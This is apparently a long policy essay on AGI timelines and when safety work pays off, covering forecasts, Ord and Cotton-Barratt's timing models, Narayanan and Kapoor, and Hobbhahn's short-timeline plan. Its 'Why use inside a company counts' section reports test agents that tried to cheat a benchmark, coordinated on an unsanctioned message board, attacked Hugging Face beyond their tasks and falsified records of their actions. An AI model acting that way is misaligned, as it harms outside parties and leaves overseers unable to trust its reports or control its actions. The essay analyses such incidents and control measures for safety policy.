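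On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. According to *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. These forecasts differ from the expert panel's partly because the questions differ. A forecasting website needs conditions that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the target narrower and easier to reach. In late July 2026, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032, so the forecasts for the two definitions were about four years apart.

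In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it. They are estimates of how soon the milestone could come, so a successful delay measure would not prove them wrong.

The August update also shows how sensitive these dates are. Its simplest model starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model takes the uplift minus one and assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. The time left until the Automated Coder is

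t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)],

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median inputs are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the milestone arrives in spring 2028. If the uplift today is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the wait grows to 33 months. If u stays at 2 but the doubling time falls to 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it shrinks to 15.

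Nobody knows which inputs are right. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and the forecasters suspect the estimate is too high. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. The forecasters also calculated dates from the length of tasks AI can complete and from AI companies' revenue, and were somewhat encouraged by how closely all three methods agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

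Their views also change quickly. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November, the AI Futures Project titled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### What "long timelines" used to mean

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that forecasts of when extremely advanced AI will arrive now range from about three to twenty years, even among people who used to be sceptical. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with "short timelines" thought it might arrive in 10 or 20 years. Toner cites a 2016 article that took 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% that it would arrive by 2036. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and wanted to concentrate on bias, surveillance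 and poor working conditions.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That was 20 years away when Toner wrote, and by the standard she describes, 20 years was once a short timeline.

Opinion has shifted more in some groups than in others. One reader of Toner's essay replied that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also see a substantial chance that AGI will take more than 20 years. Toner's range better describes the views of people who follow AI closely than those of experts in general.

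Still, the argument that advanced AI is too far off to need attention has become much weaker. Someone who expects it in 20 years can reasonably doubt that there is an emergency now, but 20 years is not a long time to build institutions. People who want governments to concentrate on present harms therefore need a different argument.

### Why use inside a company counts

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how AI agents can do damage while their developer is only testing them.

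On 8 July, OpenAI began testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether they can break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one internal model. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and many of the agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They then found that they could communicate with one another.

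OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark was scored. The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined in anyway.

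Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The agents had also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Developers therefore cannot assume that such records are complete.

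The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so many and so long that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The exact counts are uncertain, but the main event is well established because OpenAI published its own account of it.

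The breach fits most of the definition of harmful deployment, because OpenAI was using the agents and its safeguards did not stop them from attacking another company. People can reasonably disagree about whether the harm was serious enough to count, and about whether existing methods would have prevented it. Better isolation and faster monitoring might have stopped this attack, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

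A rule that applied only at public release would have missed much of this. A regulator might check a model's safeguards against misuse by customers, but that check would not cover a company's own tests of an internal model or its in-house use of a released one. Under such a rule, a company could also keep its best system for its own research, where the AI Futures Project expects the Automated Coder to matter most.

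A rule that covers internal use needs an earlier trigger, such as a dangerous capability or the start of tests in which agents might reach outside systems. It must also require developers to report incidents, because outsiders may never hear about them otherwise. But developers run dangerous tests partly to find out what their models can do, so a rule that made testing too difficult would leave them knowing less about the danger.

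### The case that harm is already here

Many critics of AI companies don't date the start of the problem from either the forecasts or the breach. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

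DAIR (2023) replied that the letter addressed none of the harm AI companies were already causing. It said the companies exploited workers and took huge amounts of data to make products that profit a few. It also said that synthetic media was spreading, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information, and that power was becoming concentrated in very few hands. DAIR named artists whose work companies had taken and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs among the people already harmed.

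The authors wanted regulators to require companies to tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also thought that companies should be accountable for what their products generate, that the law should prevent exploitative labour practices, and that the people most affected should have a say in the rules. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the people responsible.

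Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified her as chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked three years later.

If the authors are right, much of the problem can be addressed without waiting for safety methods to mature. Companies could treat their data workers better, and legislatures could require disclosure, without a breakthrough in alignment. The missing pieces are law and enforcement. The argument is strong for the harms they list, because many of these come from business decisions that no technical safeguard would change.

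The argument is much weaker as a reason to dismiss the dangers of more capable systems. The reply called those dangers hypothetical and the digital minds imaginary, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious, or have minds in any deep sense, to break into another company's systems. The reply's point about responsibility still holds. OpenAI built the agents, gave them their tasks and failed to contain them, so describing them as rogue machines should not excuse the company.

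Others have argued that work on present and future harms can go together. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responded to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. He asked why society should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned AGI. For example, a society that AI has made less able to agree on facts may also handle a pandemic or an international crisis less well. In that case, reducing the present harm would also reduce a future one. The paper describes how AI could have these effects but does not estimate how likely they are, so it cannot show how much a given reform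 would reduce existential risk.

Some policies could help address both present harms and worse future ones. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for companies to disclose how they build their models, and METR wants them to log serious incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review them. A regulator could use both kinds of record to pursue a company over present harms and to look for signs of worse ones. Other measures serve only one of these aims, such as protecting artists' work or researching how to contain AI agents, and these may compete for money and staff.

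### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

This competition for resources is behind a common complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the complaint, such talk increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent in the debate, and these effects then draw attention away from those harms.

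Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the surge of investment, and that the investment then made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the worry did increase investment, that wouldn't prove it led anyone to neglect present harms. The paper gives more weight to the influence of executives. Executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current problems, but that wouldn't show that talk of existential risk gave them their influence.

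Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their plans before collecting the data. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

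The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments tested how headlines affect individual opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open how institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention are affected. A person can easily add one worry to another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a funder has a limited budget. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

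Testing that claim would require records of institutional actions, such as grants, committee hearings and enforcement cases, from before and after existential risk became a prominent topic in 2023. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of discussion of existential risk from the effect of ChatGPT, which made almost every concern about AI more prominent at about the same time.

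## What is the case for preventive work that takes years?

Funders and governments have to decide when to pay for safety work as well as which risks to work on. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that timing alone could plausibly change the value of an hour's work tenfold. Most experts then thought dangerous AI was decades away, and Ord recommended spending the early years on general preparation.

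### Capacity first, targeted research later

Ord's reason for waiting is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that other AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a specific risk is worth more when the risk is closer.

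Some kinds of work, however, are more valuable the earlier people do them. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills, it gains more by changing direction now than in ten years. Ord calls this course setting. What he calls self-improvement is similar. A student benefits from a degree for longer if she takes it at the start of her career, and an organisation benefits for longer if it becomes efficient early.

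Growth in money and people can matter even more. Money that earns a few per cent a year after inflation can buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. New members of a movement can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

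He was least certain about serial depth, the need to do some research in sequence. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, whereas Soares's model has research chains 25 years long.

Ord concluded that people should first build general capacity, such as money, advocates and political influence, because they can later use it for whatever turns out to matter most, and that most targeted research should come later. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, and that work on growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. These are order-of-magnitude guesses. He also allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is credible or to attract academics to the field, but he valued it mainly for its effect on capacity.

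### What survives when the dates move closer

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median among respondents from a group of 100 top AI researchers was 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead.

Ord's argument for growth depends heavily on that wait. Suppose an hour invested in growth becomes (1 + g)ᵀ hours of work after T years, with g set at 20% for illustration. One hour then becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, close to Ord's hundred, but only about 2.5 after five years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2028. By then, an hour invested at the end of 2026 would have become only about 1.3 hours. Recruits also need training, and that training does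 nothing to prevent a danger that arrives before they finish.

Nearsightedness, the worry that people who start early may work on the wrong problem, is also a weaker objection than it was in 2014, when researchers could only guess what kind of AI system would become dangerous. They can now study models that cheat on tests, and they can read the transcripts of agents that attacked a real company. They may still choose the wrong problem, but they have much better evidence.

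Both of Ord's reasons for postponing targeted research therefore weaken as the danger gets closer. He expected this, and wrote that the best career advice might shift over the decades from movement building to specialist technical work. Even if the 2040 forecast had held, nearly half of the wait would be over by now.

The argument is still persuasive for anyone who thinks advanced AI may take much longer. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI if it arrives this century, which would leave time to train people and build organisations. Ord argued in 2026 for planning across a broad range of dates. Course setting is also useful when time is short, provided it is quick, because a team with two years left could spend both on the wrong project.

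### Why early choices are hard to undo

Ord ended by wondering whether he had missed a major effect. One candidate is that early choices in a technology can be difficult or expensive to reverse. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued this in 2022, using the internet as an example. Its designers did not build security into many of the early protocols, which still causes problems. Adding a safety feature late usually costs more than including it from the start. Sometimes the feature can't be added late at all, and the developer has to release the system without it.

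Hendrycks and Mazeika call the lasting influence of early work "founder effects". They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions happen early in a system's development. The figure is old and doesn't show how many accidents result from those decisions. It also concerns a single system, whereas AI companies replace their models so often that a developer can make its early decisions again with the next one. The argument for early work is stronger for things that many models share and that change more slowly, such as benchmarks, training methods and the habits of the people who build the models.

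Benchmarks are the clearest example. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a good benchmark turns a vague research goal into one that many people can work on. In 2026, the AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could make rapid progress on deception and sycophancy because people had already built tests for those problems, without needing to know that AI agents would use them.

Early research can also make safety cheaper. A company under pressure from competitors is more likely to include a safety feature if it costs little and hardly reduces the model's abilities. The company's safety culture, meaning its staff's attitudes and beliefs about safety, affects whether anyone insists on the feature. People who join a field early go on to train and hire others, so they can pass on good or bad habits.

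Patient work can also help in an emergency. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Encryption is a recent example. In early December 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the US government and eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They could ask for this because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had requested proposals for standards in 2016 and published the first finished ones in 2024.

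Early safety work may also bring dangerous systems closer, even when it improves safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a model on users' preferences can make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest that researchers measure each method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and favour methods that improve safety without adding much capability. This advice is useful, but following it requires researchers willing to give up methods that companies would gladly pay for.

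### How long institutions take to build

Building institutions may take even longer than research. An international technical standard commonly takes about three years to go from proposal to publication, and sometimes longer. Companies then need time to adopt it.

| Institution | Early step | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower proposes it in 1953 | It begins work in 1957 | 4 years |
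| Post-quantum encryption standards | The US standards institute requests proposals in 2016 | It publishes the first standards in 2024 | 8 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The UN General Assembly calls for an agreement in 1961 | The treaty enters into force in 1970 | 9 years |
| Auditing of US public companies | Congress requires independent audits in 1933 | Congress creates a board to inspect the auditors in 2002 | 69 years |

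These times could have been shorter, because part of each delay was political. Congress, for example, created the auditors' board only after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. But institutions usually have to keep changing after they first start working. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed decades of diplomacy since the treaty, as well as continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

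AI auditing is at an early stage. A company can let outsiders in quickly, as OpenAI did when it gave Wijk and colleagues six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. But an auditing profession also needs agreed methods, enough trained staff, and protection from the companies it inspects.

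If Kokotajlo is right about 2028, a government that starts now could not build a mature audit profession or a treaty organisation in time, but it might still get a useful first version of either. If AI takes until the 2040s, starting now could give these institutions time to make mistakes and correct them.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect there to be time for work that takes years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

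Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but a hospital has to test it, train staff and change its procedures. When Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

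Hospitals have good reason to be careful. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on a doctor's diagnosis.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Most of their proposals are preventive. They want more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and expect these to help whether or not their view of AI is correct. They also favour competition and open models, which anyone can download and run, but accept that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing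 such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they think governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If many products then depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model could affect them all.

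In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend this into a case against "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that such measures need a stronger justification, but they think testing models before release could be worthwhile if it gives defenders more time to prepare.

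Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. They expect slow economic change because organisations adapt slowly. Their safety case rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, rather than on slow diffusion leaving enough time for resilience. Someone can therefore accept the economic forecast and reject the safety conclusion. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly this, finding their account of the labour market persuasive but thinking that the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary measures.

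### Harm that does not wait for diffusion

Slow diffusion gives little protection against a small group that wants to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their 2026 essay, writing that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about defenders because of what happened with earlier software. Automated tools have been better than people at finding some security flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The transition was still rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

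Those organisations also tend to adopt new technology slowly. This can make the danger worse, because a criminal can use a new model this week while a hospital may need years to replace its software. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 essay that open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a new model therefore gives defenders a few months at most, which supports their view that restriction cannot replace resilience. Resilience work that takes years also has to begin before the capability exists.

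Biological attacks leave more room for defence. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to get without restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that a national policy now existed for screening nucleic acids, which include DNA.

Harm from inside an AI company is harder to fit into their framework. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to prove itself reliable in less important settings before anyone let it make consequential decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such permission, and no customer had to adopt them first. The attack does support the advice to limit what each system can access and to monitor what it does. But it counts against the assumption that risks arise mainly when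 people put AI to use in the wider world. (Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so slow commercial adoption says little about what armed forces will do.)

An intelligence explosion could also begin inside a company while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this kind of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of those limits come from the need for real-world experience and from institutional rules, so a better design cannot remove them.

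Narayanan has since become somewhat more cautious about how widely the framework applies. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, although they admitted in a note that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, he wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement, but he was still not very worried about that. A policymaker who is more worried than he is cannot take reassurance from slow diffusion, because the framework may stop applying in the case that worries them.

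The two camps agree on more policy than this dispute suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in warning that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. All of them want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during training as well as at the end, and governments to build the expertise to follow what companies are doing. They also agree that if AI matching top human experts at virtually everything arrives within the next decade, the normal technology view will have proved wrong. A government inspector inside a company could see signs of such AI long before they appeared in employment figures, but only if the government had already hired and trained that inspector.

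## What is the case for measures that work now?

Safety work that takes ten years can't protect against a danger that arrives in five. Cotton-Barratt (2015) accepted much of Ord's case for building capacity first, but argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when dangers will arrive is a reason to do more direct work now. Many people will get a chance to work on dangers that arrive late, but only people working today can do anything about those that arrive early.

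### Why an unlikely early danger may deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt compared a case where roughly human-level general AI comes "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with one where it comes "later", in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra safety work on either case is the probability of that case multiplied by the chance that the work changes the outcome.

How much an extra year of research helps depends on how much work other people will do. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or 100,000, each doubling of the effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year adds ten times as much to the chance of success when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000. The total is usually smaller when there is less time, so each contribution helps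 more.

The ratio between the value of extra work on the soon case (S) and on the later case (L) is

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)],

where p is the probability of facing the case, r is all the work people will do on it before they need the answer, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The last of these allows for Ord's nearsightedness.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median answers were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work. By these estimates, extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

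His second model reverses the result. It assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to today's effort adds 1% to the total, whenever the deadline comes. A short deadline then gives no advantage, and only probability and the amount of work already done on each case matter. The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the later case. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

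Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were also so uncertain that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term and about 150 with the highest. He concluded only that people should take early scenarios seriously and were perhaps neglecting them. Later research has not settled the matter. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* favours spending more now, while Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether short timelines offer more leverage.

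His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters no longer think AI by then is unlikely. If the two cases were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model's ratio would rise from 3.3 to 15. But far more people now work on AI that might arrive soon, so that work probably gains less from being neglected.

The model also assumes that a little more work always helps a little. This is false for research that cannot be finished before the danger arrives, so the argument supports only work that can be finished in time.

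This leads to different priorities from Ord's. Cotton-Barratt favoured direct research over recruiting people who might contribute decades later. He thought researchers could assume a particular kind of AI would arrive and solve the problem for that kind, though a more general solution would be better if there were time. He also suggested separate efforts for the two cases, since a single strategy might handle both badly.

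In an online discussion of the report, he gave examples of work for the early case: studying the most plausible designs for AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case teaching them proved easy. He admitted that all of this might turn out useless. Containment, at least, now looks like a good choice, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

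Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid working on early scenarios because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, there is a 99% chance that the work will look like a waste afterwards. He also saw a risk that people who do this work could sound certain that AI is close, and then find it harder to get attention for the danger later if it does not arrive. That risk is greater now that some forecasters name particular years.

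### Do the dates change what people should do?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, doubted that more precise estimates of when AGI will arrive would help much. He accepted that someone who expects AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expects it in a hundred, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same within a more reasonable range. In his view, developers should assess risks more rigorously and coordinate with one another, competent people should join companies and governments, and governments should start on serious regulation.

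He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, and they were right, but this did not help them prepare much. People still had to examine each system when it arrived, and some of the risks were impossible to anticipate.

A reply posted in December 2022 took the opposite view, at least when timelines differ by more than a couple of years. It compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later, and attached a probability to each judgement. The figures below express confidence that a priority matters more in one world than in the other, not the likelihood that it will succeed.

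| Priority | Matters more if AGI arrives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage AI companies to take security and safety seriously | Before 2030 | 85% |
| Reach senior researchers and highly motivated young people | Before 2030 | 80% |
| Improve how AI companies govern themselves | Before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public | Before 2030 | 60% |
| Build a broad community of people concerned about AI | After 2030 | 90% |
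| Build an AI safety community in China | After 2030 | 80% |
| Work with national governments | After 2030 | 65% |

The reasoning behind the first half of the table is that an early AGI would probably come from one of fewer than 15 companies already trying to build it. Advocates could talk to those companies directly, but changing national policy would take too long. With more time, more companies and some governments would join the race, China would be more likely to lead it, and new recruits would have years to recruit others.

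Critics answered that companies rarely accept expensive restrictions unless a government can fine them or keep them out of a market. If so, anyone trying to improve company behaviour quickly may still need governments to act, even though governments are slow.

The advice about publicity is out of date. The worry was that telling the public about AGI would draw governments into the race, and the reply limited the advice to a time when governments knew little about the subject. That time has passed. Amodei has publicly asked for a slowdown, and members of Congress have proposed outlawing the most powerful AI.

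Short timelines also seemed to justify more risk. If an important organisation does not exist and the available founders are good but not ideal, a funder with plenty of time should wait for better ones, but a funder who expects AGI within a few years may have to support the people available now. One critic objected that moving a median forecast by two years changes the probability that AGI arrives by any particular date by only a few percentage points, which is a poor reason to take more risk. Taking that risk could also do lasting damage if there turned out to be time to be careful. The reply was that large funders should plan for many dates, but individuals and small organisations usually have to pick one to work towards.

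In response to Brundage's post, a technical researcher wrote that with five years left he would scale up the best existing methods, with ten he would look for new concepts, and with twenty he would train people and help build the field. Another reader pointed out that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years doubles the chance that a safety measure designed for that period gets used, so it can justify spending twice as much on that measure. Brundage agreed that some very expensive projects and some alignment research might be exceptions to his argument.

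Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly people describe an action. "Start serious regulation" is good advice whether one is planning for 2028 or 2045, but a legislator still has to choose between a reporting rule that can start next year and an inspectorate that would take a decade to set up. An action can also be right on every timeline but far from enough on the shortest one.

In October 2024, Brundage wrote that he had come to believe most policymakers would not act unless they felt the situation was urgent, though he still thought many of the right policies did not depend on exact dates. Governments had received many warnings about pandemics before COVID, for example. On this view, credible dates matter because they affect whether policymakers act, even if they do not change which policies are best.

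### What to do with two or three years

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *What's the short timeline plan?* In it, he imagined an AI company asking him for help. The company expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow his plan, but refuses to delay by more than three months. Hobbhahn (2025) wanted to have a good answer ready and thought nobody had published one, so he offered a first attempt and asked others to improve on it.

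His plan assumes no scientific breakthrough in alignment and no major treaty or law. It has two minimum goals. First, the company must protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and from the model itself, because other safety measures do little for a copy that someone else controls. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. If the company meets both goals, it can use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year to prepare for more powerful systems.

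Hobbhahn put six things first:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what actually drives their behaviour
- monitoring that reasoning, and the models' actions, in detail
- developing "control" methods, which limit the harm a model could do even if it is scheming
- learning when and why models scheme
- building better tests of both abilities and behaviour
- strengthening physical security and cybersecurity

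Each of the first three is a backup in case the others fail. Monitors that read the written reasoning are the main defence if that reasoning is reliable, but otherwise the company has to rely mainly on control methods that work without it. Hobbhahn thought readable reasoning was worth having even if it doubled the cost of ordinary uses or made high-stakes uses cost five times as much.

Events since then support these choices but don't show that they are enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stated in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their tasks, so a system that monitored that reasoning in real time might have raised the alarm much sooner than OpenAI did. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so developers may soon have to rely more on the second line of defence.

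Hobbhahn's second tier contains improvements to current alignment training, basic research on interpretability and oversight, more openness about companies' plans, and a culture that puts safety first. He thought basic research had some value, but with two or three years left, he considered it "too risky of a bet" to build a plan around.

That choice causes a long delay if the forecast is wrong. If alignment needs a 25-year chain of research like the ones in Soares's model, researchers who start in 2025 finish in 2050. If they first spend ten years improving monitors because AGI always seems two years away, they finish in 2060, and no sudden increase in funding can recover the lost decade.

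*Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) gives a reason to continue slow work even if AGI is close. A future AI could take over an unfinished research agenda, and without that agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Hobbhahn similarly suggested that researchers might write a hundred project proposals now and leave AI systems to carry them out. Both ideas depend on people being able to tell whether the finished work is right. Bowkis and colleagues think this will be hardest for the conceptual questions that slow research tries to answer.

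Another objection, from one reader, is that Hobbhahn's list is mostly for AI companies and excludes work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or more useful if it did. The reader's alternative included demonstrating AI's dangerous abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding in advance what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. Governments can act suddenly after a shock, as the United States did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

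Hobbhahn acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. He compares it to putting brakes on a car without considering seatbelts or airbags, and notes that a company unwilling to wait more than three months may be equally unwilling to pay extra for readable reasoning.

### Safeguards for an unknown date

Shah and colleagues propose an "anytime" approach for Google DeepMind. It does not depend on a particular date, because a developer could add its safeguards whenever they are needed. The approach excludes any method that requires a completely new kind of AI, even if that method would be safer.

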